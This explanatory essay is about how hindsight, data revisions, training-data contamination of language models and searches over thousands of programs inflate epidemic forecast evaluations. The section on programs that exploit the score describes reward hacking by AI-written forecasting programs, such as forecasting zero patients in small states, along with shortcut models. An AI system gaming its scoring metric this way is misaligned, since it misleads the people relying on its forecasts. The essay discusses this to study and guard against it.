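Choosing a test's start date after the event can also introduce hindsight. On 15 February, one model of the German epidemic was the first to forecast an upturn. It extended recent trends county by county, so it may have picked up early growth in a few states. A researcher who tested the models only from that date would conclude that it was uniquely good at anticipating turns. But it had already predicted turning points earlier in the decline that did not happen.

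### Language models trained after the epidemic

A language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, its training cutoff. If the cutoff is later than the forecast's start date, the text may include the outcome. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that general knowledge of what happened can inflate the model's apparent accuracy, even if the model doesn't reproduce any passage word for word.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to predict how people in France would change their contacts during the autumn wave of 2020. The researchers started with diaries in which 650 people had listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each person and week, the language model received the diary, the control measures and recent epidemic figures, and selected the meetings that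 would still take place. The researchers converted these selections into contact rates between four age groups, which a compartmental model used to project hospital admissions. Each projection then became part of the following week's prompt.

The new method's four-week forecasts started on 13 weekly dates between 14 September and 7 December, a period that included the rise, the second national lockdown and the decline. Their mean weighted interval score (lower is better) was 1,298. The same compartmental model scored 2,443 when it used contact rates based on mobility data and kept the latest ones fixed. Three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148. The new method was no better than ARIMA one week ahead, so its advantage came at longer horizons. Its 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes.

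The forecasts assumed that the control measures in force at the start date would continue. This was right for a back-test, because a forecaster could not have known the later measures for certain, but it made the forecasts worse at the turning point. The forecasts from the weeks beginning 12 and 26 October, which extended into the lockdown, had the largest errors. When the researchers supplied the measures that France later introduced, the forecasts that spanned the start of the lockdown turned downward. Those runs are useful for studying policies but are not forecasts, because they use the date of the lockdown.

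GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its training text almost certainly covered COVID-19 in France. Mao and colleagues left the disease's name and the calendar dates out of the prompt to make the episode harder to recognise, but the prompt still named France and gave exact epidemic figures. They therefore tested two other versions, one with fewer clues and one with more.

| Information in the prompt | Mean WIS | 95% interval coverage |
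|---|---|---|
| No country, and words such as "high" instead of counts | 1,380 | 96.2% |
| France and exact counts (main test) | 1,298 | 96.2% |
| France, exact counts, COVID-19 and the calendar week | 1,241 | 94.2% |

The scores improved with each set of clues, as one would expect if the language model recognised the episode. However, the differences are small and come from a single wave. Replacing counts with words also removes legitimate information, which could make the forecasts worse even without contamination. The version with the fewest clues still scored 44% lower than the mobility-based model (lower is better), so recognising the episode probably does not explain most of the improvement over that model.

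Hiding the clues can't remove what the language model learned about lockdowns in general. In September 2020, France had been through one lockdown. GPT-4o mini was trained on text written after several lockdowns, in France and elsewhere, which could have improved its predictions even if it never recognised the country or the year. The back-test is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would have worked in 2020. This matters less for predicting how well it would work in a future pandemic, because the model would already have that knowledge. But people may respond differently to a new disease, and Mao and colleagues accept that the method still needs testing in a new epidemic.

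The study also used hindsight in more ordinary ways. The compartmental model included the Alpha variant, which British authorities first announced in mid-December 2020, after the last start date. The admissions data included later corrections for reporting delays. Neither explains the lead over the mobility-based model, which had the same advantages.

Other researchers are trying to measure contamination directly. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the inflation of a score as

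inflation = honest average error − average error in the back-test

for questions whose answers became known before the training cutoff. The honest error is the error the model would have made without the leaked knowledge. Nobody can observe this, so the paper sets out to estimate it. Its framework records how long before or after the cutoff each answer became known, and measures each question's difficulty with information that does not depend on the model, such as what a crowd of people predicted at the time. The result is an adjusted score and a confidence interval for the inflation. Applying this to epidemics could be difficult, because a recent language model may have only one or two waves after its cutoff.

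Telling a language model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent hindsight. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested three language models on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It argues that such instructions fail because the models cannot reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after the start date. Its method checks the claims in the model's reasoning and keeps only those it can verify as valid for that date. The loss of accuracy under this rule varied between tasks, and the paper uses it to estimate how much of the original accuracy came from knowledge of later events.

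Time-series models trained on large collections of public data could have a similar problem if the collections include the series researchers later test them on. Developers could help by publishing a list of the training series and their end dates. Leaving out the exact test series would not be enough, because a model tested on French admissions could still learn the timing of a wave from German cases.

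### Putting the plan and the forecasts on record

Testing on archived versions of the data is the minimum safeguard against hindsight. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database with an "as of" feature, which returns the data as they stood on an earlier date. McDonald and colleagues used this database for their back-test, and its developers have used it to build live forecasts since July 2020.

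A further safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. The German and Polish hub's organisers registered their protocol on 8 October 2020 to prevent selective reporting and hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how predictable past events were. The protocol named the median ensemble as the main ensemble and focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

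The plan also committed the organisers to reporting the two parts of the study together. Most models struggled to beat the persistence baseline for cases in autumn 2020, but most beat it in early 2021. A researcher who chose the period afterwards could have reported only the early 2021 results. Over both periods, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained just 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

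The ensemble's measured advantage also depended on the choice of baseline. For German cases two weeks ahead in early 2021, its WIS was 27% lower than the persistence baseline's, but only 13% lower than that of the baseline that extended recent growth. The organisers note that at least one simple baseline will usually fit a given period in hindsight, so they recommend specifying a small set in advance.

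The organisers had also decided beforehand to exclude the forecasts of 4 January 2021 because they expected reporting problems after the holidays. The ensemble's forecast of German deaths made that day turned out to be poor. If they had excluded it after seeing the result, readers might reasonably have suspected them of hiding a failure.

A correct forecast of a turning point is much more convincing if a forecast hub time-stamped it beforehand, as FluSight did with Google's forecasts in 2025–26. Polish COVID-19 cases peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. The ensemble and most of the individual models in the hub covering Poland forecast a continued rise, but two models built by Polish teams predicted the downturn. The teams later explained that they had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March and possible seasonal effects. Their forecasts were already on record, so nobody could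 have added those assumptions after the peak, although this example covers only one peak.

### The same model in a back-test and in live use

Influpaint has both a test on past data and a record of live forecasts for the same two influenza seasons. It treats a season as an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*). A diffusion model, the type of AI used to generate pictures, fills in the future weeks from those already observed.

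| Season | Test | Rank by WIS | 50% interval coverage | 90% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Back-test | 5 of 33 | 48% | 85% |
| 2023–24 | Live | 24 of 27 | 29% | 72% |
| 2024–25 | Back-test | 8 of 43 | 51% | 85% |
| 2024–25 | Live | 1 of 36 | 15% | 53% |

In 2023–24 the model ranked near the top in the back-test and near the bottom in live use. In 2024–25 it ranked higher in live use than in the back-test, although the competing models differed and the live version came 11th on relative WIS. Coverage was lower in live use in both seasons. The intervals looked nearly right in the back-test, but the live 50% intervals of 2024–25 contained only 15% of outcomes.

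Hindsight is only one possible reason that Influpaint's back-test and live forecasts performed differently. The back-test used finalized data, and Influpaint makes no correction for late reports. The back-test also used the final version of the model, while the live forecasts came from earlier versions that the researchers were still improving. The two records cannot show how much each difference contributed.

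The researchers also compared design choices on the same two seasons. The best of four mixtures of real and simulated training data had a total WIS 8% lower than the next best. Picking the best mixture this way makes the back-test look somewhat better than it should. But even the worst mixture had a lower total WIS than the FluSight ensemble (724,125 compared with 751,900), so the choice of mixture does not explain Influpaint's lead. The ensemble's task was harder because its members forecast from unrevised data.

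The simulated data may contain another leak. To train the model they tested on 2023–24, the researchers used some simulations from a project round for the 2024–25 season. The teams that made those simulations could already have seen the 2023–24 winter.

New Zealand's first winter forecasting programme provides a cleaner test of the effect of data revisions. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 reports on COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) that the researchers produced for health agencies between 6 June and 3 October 2025. After the season, they compared their live estimates of current trends with estimates from the complete data.

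Real-time estimates for COVID-19 cases usually agreed well with estimates made from later data, with the largest differences in late July. The report of 1 August gave only a 3% probability that cases had been growing on 27 July, and estimated that they were halving every 23 days. The complete data showed that cases had been roughly stable from mid-July to mid-August. Reporting delays had made the decline look steeper than it was. The researchers confirmed this by refitting the same model to the final data up to the same dates, so that only the revisions differed.

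For COVID-19 hospital admissions, the live estimates were mostly too high. Authorities added some admissions late but also reclassified others as unrelated to COVID-19. A correction that always raised the latest count would have made those estimates worse.

Influenza and RSV data changed little after publication, yet the live estimates still suggested growth near the peaks. Even with perfect reporting, an estimate made after the season would have an advantage over a live one, because it can also use data from the weeks after the peak.

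The programme's forecasts looked 28 days ahead from 20 weekly start dates, and their 95% intervals contained at least 97.7% of the daily counts for every target. But the weekly reports to health agencies did not include forecasts until 1 August. Twelve of the 20 start dates, including those around the winter peaks, came before the data in that report. The forecasts from those dates were therefore not in the weekly reports, which makes them weaker evidence than the later ones.

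### When a live season brings no regime change

Live testing is slow, and even a full year may include no regime change. In New Zealand, influenza subclade K probably arrived from Australia in August 2025 and kept activity unusually high into November and December. Most of that wave came after the reports had ended, so the forecasts were not evaluated on most of the event that would have tested them best.

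One answer is to run the live test in more places. The same subclade brought an unusually early influenza season to the northern hemisphere, where FluSight teams were forecasting live. In only 12 weekly rounds, the German and Polish hub covered an upturn in both countries and a peak in Poland. But that was during a pandemic, and other years will be quieter.

Even in a quiet season, a team can measure how much a back-test benefits from corrected data by running a model live, then rerunning the same code from the same start dates on the final data. If the live WIS is 10% worse, a 5% lead in an older back-test on final data means little, unless the rival model had the same advantage. The gap between live and back-test scores could be larger at a turning point, when a small error in the latest count can reverse the apparent trend.

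Data versions saved during a quiet season are also useful. Plank and colleagues had only one version of the data from earlier years, so they could not estimate in advance how much the counts would be revised. They now have 15 weekly versions from 2025 and can use them to build a correction for future winters.

Back-tests are still necessary for regime changes that nobody forecast in real time. A researcher can limit the hindsight by using archived data as it stood on each forecast date, recording when each feature of the model could first have been known, and asking someone else to choose the start dates. The researcher can also test the model on an epidemic that its designers have not studied.

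A team can also keep an unchanged copy of its model running, so that the copy's forecasts are already on record when the next variant arrives. By then the team will probably have a better version with no live record. Lemaitre and Lessler acknowledge this difficulty with Influpaint, whose final version did not exist during the seasons when they forecast live.

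## What happens when software tries thousands of models on the same validation window?

A forecasting team might compare a few dozen models before a season, while software that writes its own forecasting programs can compare thousands in hours or days. Each added program increases the chance that one will fit the few validation weeks by luck, so the best program's validation score becomes a poorer guide to its later accuracy. If those weeks were calm, the search will also favor programs that work best in calm weeks.

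### How much better the winner looks than it is

Suppose N models forecast equally well in the long run. On a validation window, each model's score differs from its long-run average by random noise, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. A researcher who keeps the model with the best score is keeping the luckiest one. If M is the amount by which luck improves that model's score, its expected value satisfies

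E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The proof takes two steps. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N × exp(t²σ²/2)

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward. The right-hand one holds because the largest of N positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives the formula.

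The formula is an upper limit, and the true expected value is somewhat lower.

| Models tried | Expected luck of the winner | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.1σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ |
| 2,000 | 3.4σ | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 4.3σ |

If 1,000 models all have a true average WIS of 30, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 23.5 on the validation window. It will appear 22% better than the others, but in later weeks it will average 30. The first 100 models contribute 2.5 standard deviations of this bias, and the next 900 add only 0.7.

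Real candidates differ in quality, so a search usually finds a better model as well as a luckier one. If the true averages also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of τ, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ at 1 point and σ at 2, the best of 1,000 models appears to be 7.2 points better than a typical one but is really about 1.4 points better. The search was worth running, but the selected model's validation score exaggerates the improvement fivefold.

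Luck helps the top-scoring model less when the candidates are similar. If the validation noise of every pair of models has a correlation of ρ, the expected luck shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because noise that all the models share cannot change their order. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected luck of the best of 1,000 models falls from 3.2σ to about 1.0σ. When software creates programs by rewriting earlier ones, their validation noise is probably highly correlated.

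But a search that learns from its scores can gain more from luck than the table suggests. Suppose a program has 50 yes-or-no design choices, none of which affects its long-run accuracy. On the validation window, each choice happens to shift the score up or down by the same small amount, so the scores of randomly assembled programs have a standard deviation of σ. Software can test every choice with 51 runs and keep the setting that scored better each time. The resulting program will score √50 × σ, or 7.1σ, better than average, compared with only about 2.3σ for the best of 51 randomly assembled programs.

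The upper limit still holds if N counts all the programs the search could have built. Here N is 2⁵⁰, so the limit is 8.3σ. Real design choices interact, so the effect is usually weaker, but counting only the programs the software ran can greatly underestimate how much it has fitted to the window.

### What a calm window adds

The models that score well by luck differ from one validation window to another, but the same kind of model consistently scores well in calm windows, and a larger search is more likely to find one.

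For example, a hospital's central forecasts miss by 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 25 patients in six calm weeks. Software tries different widths for the 95% interval around them and keeps the width with the best average interval score. At a later turning point, the central forecast misses by 300 patients.

| Widths tried | Winning interval | Average score, calm weeks | Score at the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
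| 3 (±100, ±200, ±300) | ±100 | 200 | 8,200 |
| 30 (±10, ±20, … ±300) | ±30 | 60 | 10,860 |
| 300 (±1, ±2, … ±300) | ±25 | 50 | 11,050 |

The larger searches find intervals that are better for calm weeks but worse for the turning point. In any validation window with fewer than 20 forecasts, the best possible 95% interval is just wide enough to cover the largest error, because even one miss would exceed the 5% that the interval allows.

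Trying only three interval widths partly protected the forecaster from overfitting to the calm validation window. Testing the chosen interval on another six calm weeks would not reveal this overfitting, because the narrow interval would probably do well there too.

### How Google's system writes forecasting programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. ERA uses a large language model to write and rewrite programs. One of its tasks was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories.

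1. The researchers give the language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule. They can add a research idea, such as a short description of a model from the COVID-19 forecast hub.
2. The language model writes a forecasting program in Python.
3. The software runs the program in an isolated environment and calculates its WIS on six weekly validation dates.
4. It adds the program and its score to a tree that records which program came from which.
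5. It selects one program from the whole tree, and the language model rewrites it after seeing the code, the score and the output.
6. The software repeats steps 3 to 5 until the tree holds 2,000 programs, then returns the one with the best validation score.

To select the next program to rewrite, ERA calculates a priority for each one:

priority = rank score + (1 / number of programs) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

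The rank score is higher for programs with better validation scores. A program's visit count is one plus the number of its descendants. The second term therefore gives a bonus to programs with few descendants, which lets the search return to an older branch when a promising one stops improving.

Aygün and colleagues report that scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. This does not show that the search has avoided overfitting, because improvement would also slow if it came only from chance, as the first table shows.

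They also compared this kind of search with repeated independent attempts by the same language model. This experiment used an influenza forecasting task and smaller trees of 128 programs. Each figure is the best of three runs.

| Language model | Best of independent attempts, validation WIS | Tree search, validation WIS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 13% |
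| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 21% |

Tree search had the lower score with all five language models, although the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is smaller than the typical difference between runs, which is about one point. These scores come from the validation window that guided the search, so they show that tree search is better at optimising for that window. This could mean better programs, more luck or both, and only scores on later dates could distinguish between them.

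### The 2024–25 back-test

For the main COVID-19 test, Aygün and colleagues ran 14 searches with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one for every two weeks of the 2024–25 season. Each search used six weekly dates for validation, and its winning program then forecast from the next three dates. Together the 14 programs had an average WIS of 26, about 10% lower (better) than the hub ensemble's 29.

Choosing a model that happened to do well on the validation window cannot explain this lead, because the scores come from dates after each window. Revised data might explain it, since the researchers used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the hub's teams used the incomplete counts available each week. In the study of US hospital regions described earlier, corrected data improved forecasts of COVID-19 case rates by up to 10%. Hospital admissions may need smaller corrections than cases,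 but the advantage from revised data could still be about as large as the lead.

The validation scores may also have used outcomes from the test period. In one split, the last validation date was 29 March 2025 and the first test date was 5 April. The hub's forecasts cover the current week and the next three, so a forecast dated 29 March extends to 19 April. If the researchers scored every validation date at all four horizons, as their list of splits suggests, a quarter of the validation scores in that window depended on outcomes from 5 April or later. A forecaster working at the time could not have known those outcomes, and the test forecasts had to predict them too.

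A live forecaster would have had to end that window on 8 March, or score the later dates only at the horizons whose outcomes were already known. A program chosen partly for its accuracy in early April would tend to suit the level of admissions in those weeks. Nobody knows how much this affected the average of 26.

The researchers also replaced missing values with zeros so that the search could find programs that ran without errors. A program cannot then distinguish zero patients from a missing report, which matters in data that span the 2024 pause in mandatory hospital reporting.

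The 14 searches are less varied than 14 searches on separate windows would be, because each validation window shares four of its six dates with the next. Only five windows of that length fit into the period without overlapping. All 14 searches also use data from one season of one disease.

### Fourteen winning strategies on three dates

The claim that ERA produced 14 models that beat the hub's ensemble comes from a separate, much smaller comparison. The number 14 appears in both tests by coincidence.

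Aygün and colleagues had ERA recreate eight of the hub's models from their public descriptions. They then asked Gemini to combine the ideas behind each pair of models, and ran a new search for each hybrid. Two other Google tools, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, supplied more ideas. All the searches used the same validation window, from 22 February to 29 March 2025, and the researchers tested the results on forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April.

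Ten hybrids, two Deep Research ideas, one AI co-scientist idea and one recreated model had a better average score than the ensemble. Nine programs did worse than the persistence baseline. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined, which suggests that combining models often helped.

Three dates, four horizons and 52 places give 624 forecasts per strategy. But these forecasts cover only six different weeks, and many of the strategies share parent models. If the ensemble happened to do badly in those weeks, many related strategies would beat it together, so 14 strategies beating it would not amount to 14 separate confirmations.

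The *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, gives average scores for those three dates.

| Forecast | Average WIS, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Best hybrid | 11.63 |
| Hub ensemble | 12.85 |
| Google's model from the season-long test | 14.39 |

The model that represents Google's season-long approach scored 12% worse than the ensemble on the three April dates, even though that approach beat the ensemble by 10% over the season. The researchers replied that they had chosen the dates blindly and that their model happened to perform poorly in that period. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means three dates can reverse a ranking. The 14 strategies that beat the ensemble on these dates might not have done so in January.

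A referee asked whether the validation scores had shown in advance which strategy would do best. The researchers replied that the best hybrid in April had ranked second in validation, and that the strategies ranked in broadly the same order on both sets of dates. This is good evidence that the search found strategies with some real skill. However, the hybrid's score of 11.63 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers identified that hybrid as the best after seeing the test results. The test score of the strategy that ranked first in validation would be a fairer estimate of what the method can achieve.

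### Was it a lucky calm period?

The same referee raised the problem of calm weeks. In some periods of COVID-19, the referee wrote, "simply predicting a low constant value with low variance" can improve scores a great deal, and the referee asked for plots to check that the system had not found such a period by luck.

In response, the researchers added plots of the April forecasts and of the whole season. They wrote that the AI-written models captured changes in trend better than the ensemble, including in volatile periods. After seeing the April plots, the referee noted that the best hybrid's forecasts looked almost like straight lines. The referee added that the AI-written models' clearest advantage was narrower intervals that usually still contained the outcome. In their caption, the researchers also attributed the models' success to these intervals.

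Narrow intervals that contain the outcome are better forecasts for those weeks. But a search over a calm window would select them whether or not they would still contain the outcome at a turning point. The April scores suggest a quiet period, since the ensemble's average WIS was less than half its season average, and WIS tends to fall when admissions are low.

The best hybrid combined a model that follows the reproduction number with one based on historical averages for the time of year. The averages pull forecasts toward the usual seasonal level, which helps when an epidemic follows its normal course but could make forecasts too low when a new variant causes a wave at an unusual time.

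The season-long test is more demanding because its forecasts cover the winter, running from mid-November to the end of May. But an average over those months cannot show whether the programs did better as admissions rose, as they fell, or in the quiet weeks of spring. The six-week windows also limit the information available to each search. If admissions grow throughout November and December, a window that ends just before Christmas contains only growth, and the program for January is chosen using that window.

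### Programs that exploit the score

A search can also find programs that improve the score without improving the forecasts as intended, which is called reward hacking. When another referee raised this, the researchers agreed that it was a real risk. To guard against it, they had people read the winning code and did not give the search access to test scores.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled back-tests that scoring on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking in its version of the system. Scoring on the natural scale can encourage such hacking because small outbreaks barely affect the average error. A program could forecast no patients in small states and still get the best score by doing slightly better in large ones. A person would probably notice and reject that program,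 but software that selects programs only by average error would keep developing it.

The log scale does not remove the bias of a calm window. An interval from 975 to 1,025 is still much narrower on that scale than one from 700 to 1,300, so it scores better whenever both contain the outcome.

A program can also depart from the theory it is meant to follow. Martinson and colleagues therefore added an automated judge that checks whether the code follows the scientific idea in the prompt. This check is useful because a program can score well without having the right mechanism. Aygün and colleagues report that, in a simulation of a zebrafish brain, an unrestricted search produced models that predicted activity through statistical shortcuts. The system found the true mechanism only after the researchers supplied the brain's wiring diagram. An epidemic program with a similar shortcut could forecast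 well until the pattern behind the shortcut changed.

### A holdout opened only after the search

A holdout is a test period that nobody looks at until the search has ended. Scoring the winning model on it can show how much of the model's validation score was luck. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good models, the winner's apparent gain would, on average, disappear entirely on the holdout.

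The holdout becomes less reliable if the researcher also uses it to choose among finalists. If 20 finalists are equally good and their holdout scores have the same noise of 2 points, the one with the highest score will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average.

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA more strictly on gene data than on COVID-19. To develop methods for combining measurements of single cells, they used one set of 20,000 cells to guide each search and another 20,000 to choose among repeated searches. They then tested the chosen methods on six other datasets with about 1.7 million cells. Epidemic forecasters have much less data to divide, and holding out a whole winter may leave only a few other winters for the search.

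An epidemic holdout also needs a gap before it, so that no validation forecast depends on an outcome in the holdout.

### The live season of 2025–26

In live forecasting, nobody can see the holdout data early because the outcomes haven't happened yet. Martinson and colleagues used their system to forecast influenza, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025–26 US respiratory season. They combined the programs it had written into ensembles, which consistently matched or outperformed the ensembles of CDC's forecast hubs. The RSV result is especially encouraging because the system had very little past data to learn from.

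In the earlier back-test, the ERA researchers searched for new code every two weeks. For live forecasting, they were instead trying to find one program per disease that would work across places and periods, as they explained in a letter to Nature in February 2026. This should make the result depend less on the most recent six weeks, although it still depends on how many turning points were in the data used for the search.

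Shamsi reported that Google's model came first in CDC's influenza ranking, which provides an outside check. The FluSight ensemble it beat also included Google's forecasts, since CDC listed a Google model among the contributors in February 2026. The ensemble takes a median, so one very good member can improve it only slightly.

These results show that programs written by an AI system can forecast a real season as well as the best human teams, without corrected data or knowledge of what happened next. Luck in the validation window cannot explain the result, because it would not have carried over to the new season.

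Luck during the season is harder to rule out. If all 39 models in the ranking had been equally good, each would have had a 1 in 39 chance of coming first. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) lists two influenza models from Google, which would double the chance that one of them won to about 5%. Google's model is therefore unlikely to have been merely average. But if a dozen models were about equally good and better than the rest, each had a 1 in 12 chance of coming first. The ranking is therefore much stronger evidence that Google's model is among the best than that it is the best.

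The season did include weeks that were hard to forecast. CDC classified it as moderate in severity, but the FluSight ensemble missed both the steep rise in December and the fall in January. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak was within the range experts had expected, but the individual diseases did not behave as they expected.

First place does not show that Google's model handled those weeks well. Suppose a model's WIS is 30% lower than the baseline's in 20 quiet rounds and 20% higher in six turbulent ones. With the geometric mean that CDC uses, its relative WIS for the season is

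(0.7²⁰ × 1.2⁶)^(1/26) = 0.79

The model would look 21% better than the baseline overall, despite being worse in every turbulent round. Google's model may well have done better than this one in December and January, but readers can't tell from its rank. They would need separate scores for the rounds around the peak.

A lead in one season is also weak evidence that the lead will last. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that ensembles did better overall across seasons, while the performance of individual models varied. Influpaint, the image-based model described earlier, ranked near the bottom in one live season and first in the next.
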